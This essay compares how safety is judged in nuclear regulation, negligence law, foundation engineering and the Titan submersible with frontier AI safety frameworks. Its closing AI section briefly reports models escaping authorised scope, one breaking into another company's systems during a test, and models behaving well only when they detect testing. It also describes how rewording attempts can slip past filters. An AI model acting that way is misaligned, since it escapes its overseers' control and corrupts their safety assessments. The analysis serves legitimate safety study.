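The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." The public can read the law, but neither the act nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which applies it, defines adequate protection as a probability of harm. The commissioners decide whether protection is adequate with the advice of their engineers, mostly by asking whether a plant meets the NRC's detailed technical rules.

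In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on backfits, the changes it orders at plants that already have a licence. The rule required a backfit to increase safety substantially and by enough to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the law did not let the NRC consider cost at all. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in part. It held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or brings a plant up to that level, but may do so before ordering anything beyond it. The court struck down the rule because it did not separate these two decisions. It also said that adequate protection need not mean zero risk, and left the level to the NRC's discretion. When the group challenged the revised rule, the same court upheld it in 1989 and declined to make the NRC write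 a general definition of adequate protection.

Suppose a new pump would cost $20 million and prevent an expected $5 million of harm over the life of a plant. If the NRC thinks the plant falls short of adequate protection without the pump, the owner has to install it whatever it costs. If the NRC thinks the plant is already adequate, the pump fails the cost test and the NRC will normally not order it. An outside economist can check the $5 million estimate, but the outcome depends on whether the NRC judges the plant adequate without the pump, and there is no number to check that judgment against.

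The line isn't always clear to the NRC either. In March 2012, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it ordered three sets of improvements at American plants. It treated backup equipment and better vents as necessary for adequate protection, so their cost did not matter. It exempted the third set, gauges for spent fuel pools, from the backfit rule.

There are good reasons not to set a numerical safety limit. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for their frequency to be measured directly, so a plant's owner would have to calculate the probability, and analysts under pressure could adjust their assumptions until the plant passed. A general judgment can also account for factors such as poor management, which are hard to include in the calculation.

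The NRC published numerical safety goals in 1986. One is that a nearby resident's risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the goal works out at about 5 in 10 million a year. But the NRC did not make this its definition of adequate protection, so a plant can miss the goal and still be legally adequate. Neighbours therefore do not know how far short of the goal a plant can fall before the NRC has to act.

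American agencies must explain their decisions, and courts judge them on the reasons they gave at the time. But the Supreme Court held in 1983, in another case about the NRC, that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A private committee has a lighter duty. Under the rules of the American National Standards Institute, it must consider objections and answer them. An objector learns why her proposal failed, but she may not learn why an earlier committee permitted a stress of 20,000 pounds per square inch in a floor beam. That committee's members may have had no reason beyond their experience that such floors stood up, and some of that experience may be impossible to put into words.

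### When judges overrule a profession

Judges rarely have the training to assess an engineer's reasons, so they often ask instead whether the engineer did what others in the profession do. A profession that sets its own customs could then decide for itself what counts as negligence.

The best-known American answer to that problem is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radios, and their owner pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held that the tugs were unseaworthy without radios. He wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required," because a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a new device.

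Hand later expressed negligence as a formula. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < PL

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and would prevent a $50,000 loss that otherwise has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $500, so the owner should buy the radio. A judge can follow this without knowing much about tugs. For a reactor or a cladding panel, though, P is the thing that experts argue about, and the judge has to get it from them.

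Courts can also make mistakes when they overrule professional custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington State Supreme Court held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, although eye specialists did not routinely test people under 40. The disease affected about 1 in 25,000 people of that age, and the judges reasoned that the test was cheap and harmless. But if the test wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, testing 25,000 would produce about 1,250 false alarms for each real case. The judges did not weigh these false alarms, which may have made the doctors' custom sensible.

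English law gave doctors much more protection. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electric shock treatment because the hospital had neither restrained him nor given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. English courts apply the same test to other professions, including engineering.

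The House of Lords limited this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Expert support for a practice is not enough if the opinion has no logical basis, although the judges expected courts to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely. A judge has less to decide under this rule than under Hand's. The judge needs to decide only whether the experts have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a defensible conclusion, not which practice is best.

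In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish case that also changed English law, an obstetrician did not tell a diabetic woman that her baby had a 9 to 10% chance of getting stuck at the shoulders during birth. The obstetrician thought that the danger to the baby was small and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby was severely disabled. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, so that the patient can decide whether to take a risk after the doctor has explained how large it is.

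This is close to the separation that safety standards lack, but it is hard to copy. A patient can refuse an operation, but the tenants of a tower share the same walls, so somebody has to choose the cladding for all of them. Telling them the risk would still help, because they could then object or press for a different decision.

### Waiting for the disaster

Defenders of professional judgment can reply that the public doesn't need to follow every decision. If buildings fall down, lawsuits and an inquiry will follow, and engineers know this when they design. Draft standards are also open to comment before they take effect.

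Inquiries can obtain information that outsiders otherwise never see. The Rogers Commission published the record of damaged O-rings in enough detail for anyone to recalculate the effect of temperature. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry revealed the full story of a violent fire test that the government had kept to itself since 2001. Both inquiries could overcome the difficulties the public faces because they had the power and money to obtain documents, hire experts and explain the evidence in plain language.

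Courts and inquiries can challenge a professional judgment, but they do so late. The ruling on the tugs' radios came four years after the barges sank, and the Grenfell inquiry's final report seven years after the fire. Because inquiries follow disasters, they hardly ever examine standards that are too strict.

A clean record is also weak evidence when disasters are rare, as it was for the shuttle before *Challenger*. If the chance of a severe reactor accident is p per reactor-year, the chance of none in n reactor-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean record is good evidence only against rates higher than that. If a hundred reactors run for 30 years without a severe accident, those 3,000 reactor-years are good evidence against a rate above about 1 in 1,000. They would have to run for 30,000 years without one to give equally good evidence against a rate above 1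 in a million. After-the-fact accountability therefore works much better for a surgeon with hundreds of patients a year than for a reactor designer.

Comment periods let people object before any harm occurs, but a useful comment requires access to the draft, some idea of why the committee chose its numbers, and the training to suggest better ones. A tenant may not learn that the standard exists until the panels are already on her building.

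## How have engineers set safety levels for technologies they had no experience of?

A new technology may have no draft standard to comment on and no record of failures on which to base one. Fischhoff and colleagues gave professional judgment a low rating for such technologies, but engineers have often relied on it because they had little else.

Walter Vincenti distinguishes between normal and radical design. In normal design, engineers keep both the operational principle, which is how the device works, and the normal configuration, which is the shape and arrangement that people in the field agree usually works best. The office floor beam is an example. In radical design, at least one of these is unknown or the designers have abandoned it. The first fluorescent lamps were radical designs because their operational principle differed from that of incandescent bulbs. An incandescent bulb glows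 because a current heats a tungsten wire, whereas in a fluorescent tube a current excites mercury vapour, which makes a powder on the glass shine.

### When existing rules stop applying

Van Gorp and Van de Poel compared four Dutch projects in *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*. Two were normal designs, one for pipes and pressure vessels in chemical plants and the other for an arched bridge over a canal in Amsterdam. Laws, technical standards and certifiers' interpretations settled most, but not all, of the safety questions in these two projects. European rules required a risk analysis for the pressure vessels but didn't list the accidents it should cover, so the engineers used company standards or asked the client. The bridge designers had to decide for themselves whether to stop people from climbing the arches, which were not very steep.

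The third project was a family car that weighed no more than 400 kg, about a third of the usual weight. When a light car collides with a heavy one, the light car's occupants are in more danger. Suppose a 400 kg car and a 1,200 kg car, each travelling at 50 km/h, collide head-on and lock together. The wreck moves at (1,200 × 50 − 400 × 50) / 1,600 = 25 km/h in the heavy car's direction. The heavy car's velocity changes by 25 km/h and the light car's by 75 km/h.

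The team knew that such a light car could not do very well in the standard European crash tests. It rejected the tests, arguing that they led to heavy cars that made people feel safe without protecting them in every kind of crash. The team developed its own norms, including that the driver should feel a little vulnerable. This norm came from members' impression that they took more risks in modern cars than in an old Citroën 2CV. They may have been right, but most of them were students, and their impressions are weak grounds for giving passengers less protection.

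The fourth project was a lightweight trailer made of a composite, in this case plastic reinforced with fibres. Codes for metal structures limit "the stress", but a composite has no single stress. If a carbon-fibre part stretches by 0.1%, fibres with a stiffness of 230,000 MPa carry a stress of 230 MPa, while plastic with a stiffness of 3,000 MPa carries 3 MPa. The engineers, many of whom had trained in aerospace, therefore relied on their company's experience with composites. They considered a trailer safe if it would not break. Nobody at the company had worked on traffic safety, and the team overlooked the danger to cyclists and pedestrians.

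Only part of the existing code no longer applied to the trailer. The rules on guards that keep cyclists from going under the wheels make as much sense for a composite trailer as for a steel one. But the team took only the maximum weight and height from the road rules and decided not to study the rest.

Four projects are a small sample, and both radical ones were too early in development to have a safety record. Existing rules also have weaknesses. According to a summary of Van Gorp's doctoral research by 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, parts of them are inconsistent and ambiguous, and it is unclear whether everyone affected accepts them. Still, the public has some reason to trust a design that follows rules from a recognised process, and much less reason to trust one that follows norms the team improvised.

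### Distance as a substitute for knowledge

The engineers who built the first nuclear reactors had no reactor code to follow. In 1950 the Reactor Safeguards Committee, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed a rule of thumb for keeping the public away from them:

R = 0.01 √P

Here R is the radius of the exclusion area in miles, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts (3,000 megawatts) of heat, so the radius would be 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles. The radius grows with the square root of the power, so the area of the circle grows in proportion to the power. For this reactor, the area would be about 940 square miles, a little less than the land area of Rhode Island.

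Applying this rule did not require knowing how likely an accident was, although the committee would have liked to know. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that proof of a chance as low as one in a million would have dispelled the committee's concerns. General Electric, which ran the AEC's reactors at Hanford in Washington State, had too little operating experience and computing power to provide that proof.

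McCullough, who chaired the committee's successor, and the physicists Mills and Teller presented *The safety of Nuclear Reactors* at a conference in Geneva in 1955. They wrote that without accident statistics, it takes some judgment to determine what risk is acceptable. They concluded that operators have a moral obligation to protect the neighbours, who, unlike reactor staff, have not knowingly accepted the danger. They also thought that engineers had been very lucky so far, and that operators should be as careful after ten safe years as on the first day.

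Remote sites also allowed engineers to learn from accidents. In 1954, researchers deliberately destroyed a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert, and the explosion was stronger than they had predicted. In January 1961 another small reactor in Idaho, SL-1, exploded after someone pulled a control rod out too far. All three operators died, but few other people were near enough to be in danger.

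### The worst believable accident

Power companies wanted reactors near their customers, where they could not keep a circle 17 miles in radius empty. Engineers instead offered containment, a gas-tight building that would hold whatever escaped from a damaged reactor. An early example was a steel sphere 225 feet across, which General Electric put around a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in the 1950s.

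To show that a site was acceptable, an applicant described the maximum credible accident, the worst one that seemed believable during the plant's life. Applicants generally assumed that much of the core melted but the containment stayed intact and leaked slowly. They then calculated how much radiation people outside would receive. *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) quotes a complaint in a 1959 AEC report that the results varied widely, partly because of "different engineering judgments".

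The AEC responded in 1962 with a rule on reactor sites. A person standing at the edge of the exclusion area for the first two hours of the accident should receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid. The 25 rem limit was the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. Standards of the time would have suggested 150 rem for the thyroid, so Parillo calls the 300 rem limit somewhat arbitrary.

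The AEC's method gave distances broadly consistent with the sites it had already approved. Structural engineers later used similar reasoning when they calibrated new building codes to old ones, but they had decades of experience with ordinary buildings, while the AEC had only a few years with a few power reactors.

Containment greatly reduced the required distance. For a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, the AEC's example calculation gave an exclusion radius of 0.7 miles, compared with about 12 miles under the 1950 rule. It also called for a much larger area with few residents around the site, and about 18 miles between the reactor and the nearest sizeable town. The calculation assumed that the containment leaked 0.1% of its contents a day, or about one part in 12,000 in two hours, so the short distance was safe only if the building stayed intact.

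The AEC intended the rule as an interim measure, but such figures can last a long time. In 2019 Parillo, an NRC engineer acting as an individual, petitioned the agency to tighten the 25 rem limit, pointing out that the design limit for highly trained control room operators was only 5 rem.

### Putting a number on the accident

Congress wanted to know what would happen if a reactor's containment failed. WASH-740, a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission, examined a hypothetical accident in which a reactor about 30 miles from a major city released half its fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms. It estimated that in the worst weather, the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage.

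The study asked experts how likely a major release was. Some refused to give numbers because they thought such a calculation was impossible, or feared that a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. According to the historical chapter *Licensing Reform and Price-Anderson*, the others put the yearly chance at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor. The study warned that these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

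The study nevertheless used these estimates. With 100 reactors, 3,000 deaths per accident and the most pessimistic estimate of accident probability, the expected toll was 100 × 3,000 / 100,000 = 3 deaths a year, which the study expressed as a chance of 1 in 50 million for each American. The most optimistic estimate would have made the toll 10,000 times smaller. A disagreement this large means that the experts had very little idea of the probability, even though both numbers seem reassuringly low compared with the risk from cars.

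Industry may not have fully trusted such estimates. In the same year, General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a nuclear power station at Dresden, Illinois, unless the law protected it from liability. At an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, the expected damage from a $7 billion accident is only $70,000 a year, and at 1 in a billion it is $7. But a company might reasonably refuse even a tiny chance of ruin, even if it trusted the estimates. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case damage.

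Later estimates did not settle the question. Those below do not all refer to exactly the same accident, but they differ by far more than that could explain.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Chance per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | Opinions of willing experts | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion |
| 1965 | Limited operating record | No more than 1 in 500 |
| 1965 | Judgment, failure data and system diagrams | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
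| 1973 | Rough estimate before most of the analysis for a new study | 1 in a million |
| 1974 | Draft of that study | 1 in 17,000 |

The first of the two 1965 estimates probably reflected how short the record was more than how dangerous reactors were. AEC staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

In 1966, experts reviewing plans for larger reactors realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. People called this the China syndrome, after a joke about where the core would end up. Applicants had based the maximum credible accident on a melted core inside an intact containment, so this possibility undermined it. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would not melt, and relaxing the demands on containment in return. The AEC put more weight on emergency cooling but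 did not accept the whole proposal. One of its advisers, Clifford Beck, argued for separate lines of defence of different kinds.

General Electric also argued that regulators had concentrated on large accidents and overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. A study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supported this. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back through combinations of smaller failures. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and a shared valve with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The system fails if both pumps fail or the valve does, so its chance of failure is about 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011. The valve accounts for about 91% of the risk, although it is the most reliable part.

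In May 1973, before Rasmussen had done much of this work, he gave the commissioners the traditional figure of one in a million. Wellock calls that estimate "more judgment than method". The August 1974 draft put the chance about 60 times higher. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several parts at once, rather than from the sudden large break designers had focused on.

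Critics attacked the final report of 1975 for flawed calculations and for comparing well-measured risks, such as air crashes, with very uncertain estimates for reactors. The NRC partly rejected the report in January 1979. Two months later, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to think the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and turned the flow down. About half the core melted.

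The study had identified the right kinds of failure, even if its estimate of the overall probability was doubtful. Almost the same sequence had begun in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, but that reactor was at low power and its operators noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time. The containment there held, and little radiation escaped. General Electric had therefore been right about small mishaps, but the accident also supported Beck, because the building protected the public even though people had defeated the emergency cooling.

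### Building while watching

Foundation engineers face a milder kind of ignorance on every site because they never see most of the ground. They can assume the worst conditions everywhere, which is expensive, or assume average conditions and hope the ground is no worse. In a 1969 lecture, Ralph Peck described a third option, the observational method.

The engineer first investigates the ground well enough to know its general character. She then works out the most likely conditions and the worst that the evidence allows, and designs for the likely ones. Before construction starts, she chooses what to measure, calculates the readings to expect in the likely and the worst conditions, and decides what to do about each serious departure from the forecast. The builders then take the measurements and change the design if necessary.

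Suppose a road needs an embankment on soft clay. The engineer expects each metre of earth to raise the water pressure in the clay by 15 kilopascals, and most of that increase to disappear within three weeks. She decides in advance that the crew will stop adding earth if more than half the extra pressure remains after three weeks, and will remove the top metre if the edge of the embankment moves more than 10 mm in a day. Peck's examples include a deep excavation in Chicago, where the contractor designed the struts that propped up the sides for likely loads, measured the load in every strut and kept spares ready, of which it needed only a few.

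AI developers sometimes justify the gradual release of their models in a similar way, but Peck's method has strict conditions. The engineer must still be able to change the design, and there must be time to act between the warning and the failure. Clay under an embankment often moves for days before it slides, and a crew can stop work in an hour. But a crack in brittle metal can cross a plate in a fraction of a second, so a gauge would detect it too late for anyone to act.

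The forecasts and responses must also stay fixed when the readings are bad, because designing for likely conditions just produces a weaker structure if nobody acts on the measurements. In 2004 an excavation beside Nicoll Highway in Singapore collapsed and killed four people. Its walls had moved more than the design allowed, and the contractor had responded by recalculating and raising the limits. NASA had done much the same when it began comparing O-ring damage with earlier damage instead of with the design.

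### *Titan*

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built the submersible *Titan* to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. The water pressure there is about 5,500 pounds per square inch. Deep-diving craft usually carry people inside a metal sphere. *Titan* had a carbon-fibre cylinder between two titanium domes, which gave more room for less weight. It was a radical design because both the shape and the material departed from the normal configuration.

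Most builders of passenger submersibles submit their craft to a classification society, a private body that reviews the design, inspects the construction and witnesses tests. OceanGate declined, arguing in 2019 that bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation." It also pointed out that operators' mistakes cause most accidents at sea. The company was partly right, since existing rules gave little guidance on carbon-fibre hulls. But that gap was a reason for more testing, and a society could have helped decide which tests were needed.

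In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, reported safety problems and objected that nobody had properly scanned the hull of its submersible for flaws. OceanGate planned to rely on sensors that would detect the sound of breaking fibres, but Lochridge warned that these might give only milliseconds of notice before an implosion. The company fired him. In March, more than three dozen people from the industry signed a letter to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and urging him to have the craft independently assessed.

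*Titan* reached the *Titanic* several times in 2021 and 2022. On 18 June 2023 it imploded on the way down and killed all five people aboard, including Rush.

The US Coast Guard's investigation board reported in August 2025 that the disaster was preventable. It blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a toxic workplace in which managers used the threat of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns. It also found weaknesses in the rules for new kinds of submersible and in the government's handling of Lochridge's complaint. The National Transportation Safety Board found in October that the hull contained several flaws and that OceanGate had not tested it enough to know its real strength.

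The sensors had provided a useful warning, though not in the way Rush intended. People aboard heard a loud bang at the end of a dive in July 2022, and the strain readings changed on later dives. OceanGate kept using the hull, but the safety board concluded that it had been damaged and that the company had misread the data.

*Titan*'s monitoring could not satisfy the conditions of Peck's method during a dive, although it resembles that method. If the sensors had given ten minutes' warning at the bottom and *Titan* had risen at 30 metres a minute, it would have climbed 300 metres and the pressure would have fallen by only about 8%. Conditions for the method were much better between dives, because OceanGate had 11 months after the bang in which to stop, cut up the hull or ask an outsider to look at the readings.

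Rush's customers had signed waivers that mentioned death, so they were more like the reactor staff of 1955 than the neighbours. But people can knowingly accept a danger only if they have some idea of how large it is, and even a careful customer could not have learned from the waiver what the strain gauges had recorded.

### Room to be wrong

The reactor engineers of 1950 did not understand their reactors much better than OceanGate understood its hull. They did better mainly because they allowed for being wrong. Building reactors in empty desert protected the public even if a reactor did something nobody had foreseen, and the containment at Three Mile Island worked although both designers and operators had made mistakes. *Titan* had no second hull to protect its occupants, and adding one was impractical, so OceanGate needed to find out how the hull failed before anyone rode in it, for example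 by testing full-size hulls to destruction in a pressure tank.

Someone outside the project also needs the power to stop it. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisory committee said it did not have enough information to be confident that a fast reactor planned near Detroit would be safe there. The AEC, whose job included promoting nuclear power, approved construction anyway and at first kept the committee's report from the public. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, although no one was hurt. By then Congress had used the Price-Anderson Act to establish the committee in law and require it to publish its reports. The committee still could not veto a reactor, but the AEC could no longer overrule it without the public being able to read its advice.

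Outside review need not prevent new designs. In 2018, Triton Submarines built a two-person craft for repeated dives to the deepest point in the ocean, almost three times as deep as the *Titanic*, and a classification society certified it. Its titanium sphere was a much more familiar design than *Titan*'s carbon-fibre cylinder, so its certification does not show that *Titan*'s hull, which may have been a bad idea, would have passed.

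Extreme caution can also do harm. A permanent 17-mile circle around every large reactor would have ruled out nuclear power in much of the eastern United States, and utilities would probably have burned more coal, whose smoke also kills people. There was a good case for moving reactors closer to towns as experience grew. Around 1960 the AEC's advisers recommended roughly this, writing that novel reactors belonged at isolated sites and that the degree of isolation should depend on experience. But by 1967 utilities were ordering plants that would generate more than 1,000 megawatts of electricity, although no American power reactor that had run for several years produced even 300.

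## How do frontier AI developers decide that a model is safe enough?

The companies that build frontier AI mostly decide for themselves when a new model is safe enough to use or sell. They follow their own policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, which describe capability thresholds. These are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold might be the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework.

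### One release, step by step

In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, a model that it considered capable of serious cyberattacks. Such a decision starts with tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these tests aim to find out whether a model could increase risks such as chemical weapons or advanced cyberattacks. To test hacking ability, staff can set up practice computer systems and count how many the model breaks into. Statistics can show how precise this measurement is. If the model breaks into 30 of 40 systems, its true success rate on systems of this kind probably lies between about 60% and 86%.

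OpenAI then compares the results with its thresholds, which it calls High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The test results don't settle whether 30 practice systems count as many, or whether they are as well protected as a bank, so somebody has to judge. In August OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote that it now believed the model had.

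Low scores are even harder to interpret. A model that failed on all 40 systems could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, and it might do better with different instructions or more time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the measurement of AI safety as "still relatively immature". Google DeepMind allows for this uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below the capability level that concerns it. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that the model had not reached the level of concern.

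The next step is to assess the safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires them to reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not define "sufficiently" as a probability.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, if the attempts are independent. Testers can measure the block rate, but they have to estimate how often attackers will try and how much damage one answer would do. Developers then make a value judgment about whether the model's benefits justify the remaining risk.

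Monitoring also requires judgment. After one of its models broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI introduced automatic checks on everything its most capable models produce. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the checks add roughly 20% to the computing cost, and that OpenAI wants them to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A model that tried one password a second would make 1,800 attempts in that time. A faster alert might cost more, so OpenAI had to decide how much delay was acceptable.

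Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company staff reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the final decision together.

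A more recent account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It adds that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear which decisions the group sees. OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because the old one no longer fitted its systems.

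The company's leaders have since proposed basing thresholds partly on something easier to measure, called perplexity, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

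For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Even a perfect measure of perplexity would measure only how well a model predicts, so somebody would still have to judge how dangerous a model with a perplexity of 4 is.

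### What stands behind "very low"

Anthropic sums up its assessments in a few words. The table gives its verdicts on four models released in 2026.

| Month | Model | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage risk "very low but not negligible" |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Catastrophic risks "remain low given our current mitigations" |
| June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Alignment risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
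| July | Claude Opus 5 | Alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview" |

The first comes from an Anthropic risk report. The next two come from system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release: Anthropic (2026) on Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Sonnet 5. The blogger thezvi quotes the fourth in *Claude Opus 5*.

Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. The February report defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding cases in which people deliberately use the model to do harm. A model could therefore have a very low sabotage risk and still be useful to a terrorist, which is why Anthropic assesses the risk from chemical and biological weapons separately.

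Words like "very low" can hide large changes in risk. If "very low" covers anything below 1%, the risk could grow ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without leaving the category. Readers may also understand the words differently. In the early 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by a "serious possibility" in a report that they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

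Anthropic publishes reasons for its verdicts. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the assessment of alignment risk on eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim, drawing on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training that the assessed models received, and the results of alignment tests. Taken alone, two of the arguments support only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

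Four weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose "unlikely" means a 20% chance and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, in each case for someone who started at even odds and saw only that evidence. The combined odds are

(20/80)² × (35/65)² ≈ 0.018

or a chance of about 1.8%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four arguments share one weakness, the chance might stay close to 20%. A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could mislead several of the arguments at once, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than it believes. The seven engineers who all misjudged the same embankment may have had a similar problem.

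Some safety judgments also depend on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already rated very low. Structural engineers reasoned similarly when they calibrated new codes to old ones. Here too, the reasoning holds only if the new model closely resembles the old one.

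However, if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it is probably wrong about Opus 5 too. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each of ten models is 10% riskier than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting model, although no single step looks alarming. NASA made this kind of mistake with the shuttle's O-rings. Anthropic guards against it to some extent by acknowledging in the cards for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 that the risk has risen.

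*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, praises the card's thoroughness but argues that some verdicts are "more confident than the methods warrant." Its reassuring conclusions repeatedly depend on comparisons or tests that other findings in the card put in doubt. The critique adds that these problems don't show the model to be unsafe. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, similarly questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

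### Deciding to wait

Developers sometimes decide that a model is not safe enough. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it holds models back when they need more time to meet its safety standards, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. The Wall Street Journal had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the wait probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to meet a higher standard it had set for itself. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports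 that he said no safety incident had prompted the decision.

These delays were expensive, so they are evidence that the companies take their assessments seriously, but they are weaker evidence about how much risk the companies accept. An outsider who knows only that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standards cannot tell whether it was far too dangerous or only slightly worse than Astra, which OpenAI released. OpenAI may have been too cautious with GPT-6.1 Astra or not cautious enough with Astra.

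A company that voluntarily raises its safety standard can also lower it. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, complained that the third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. By July, Anthropic had issued *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the August risk report lists updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for models that automate AI research. Some of these revisions may well have been improvements, but when a threshold and a model both change within a few months, it is hard to tell whether the developer adjusted the threshold to fit the model.

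### What the frameworks leave out

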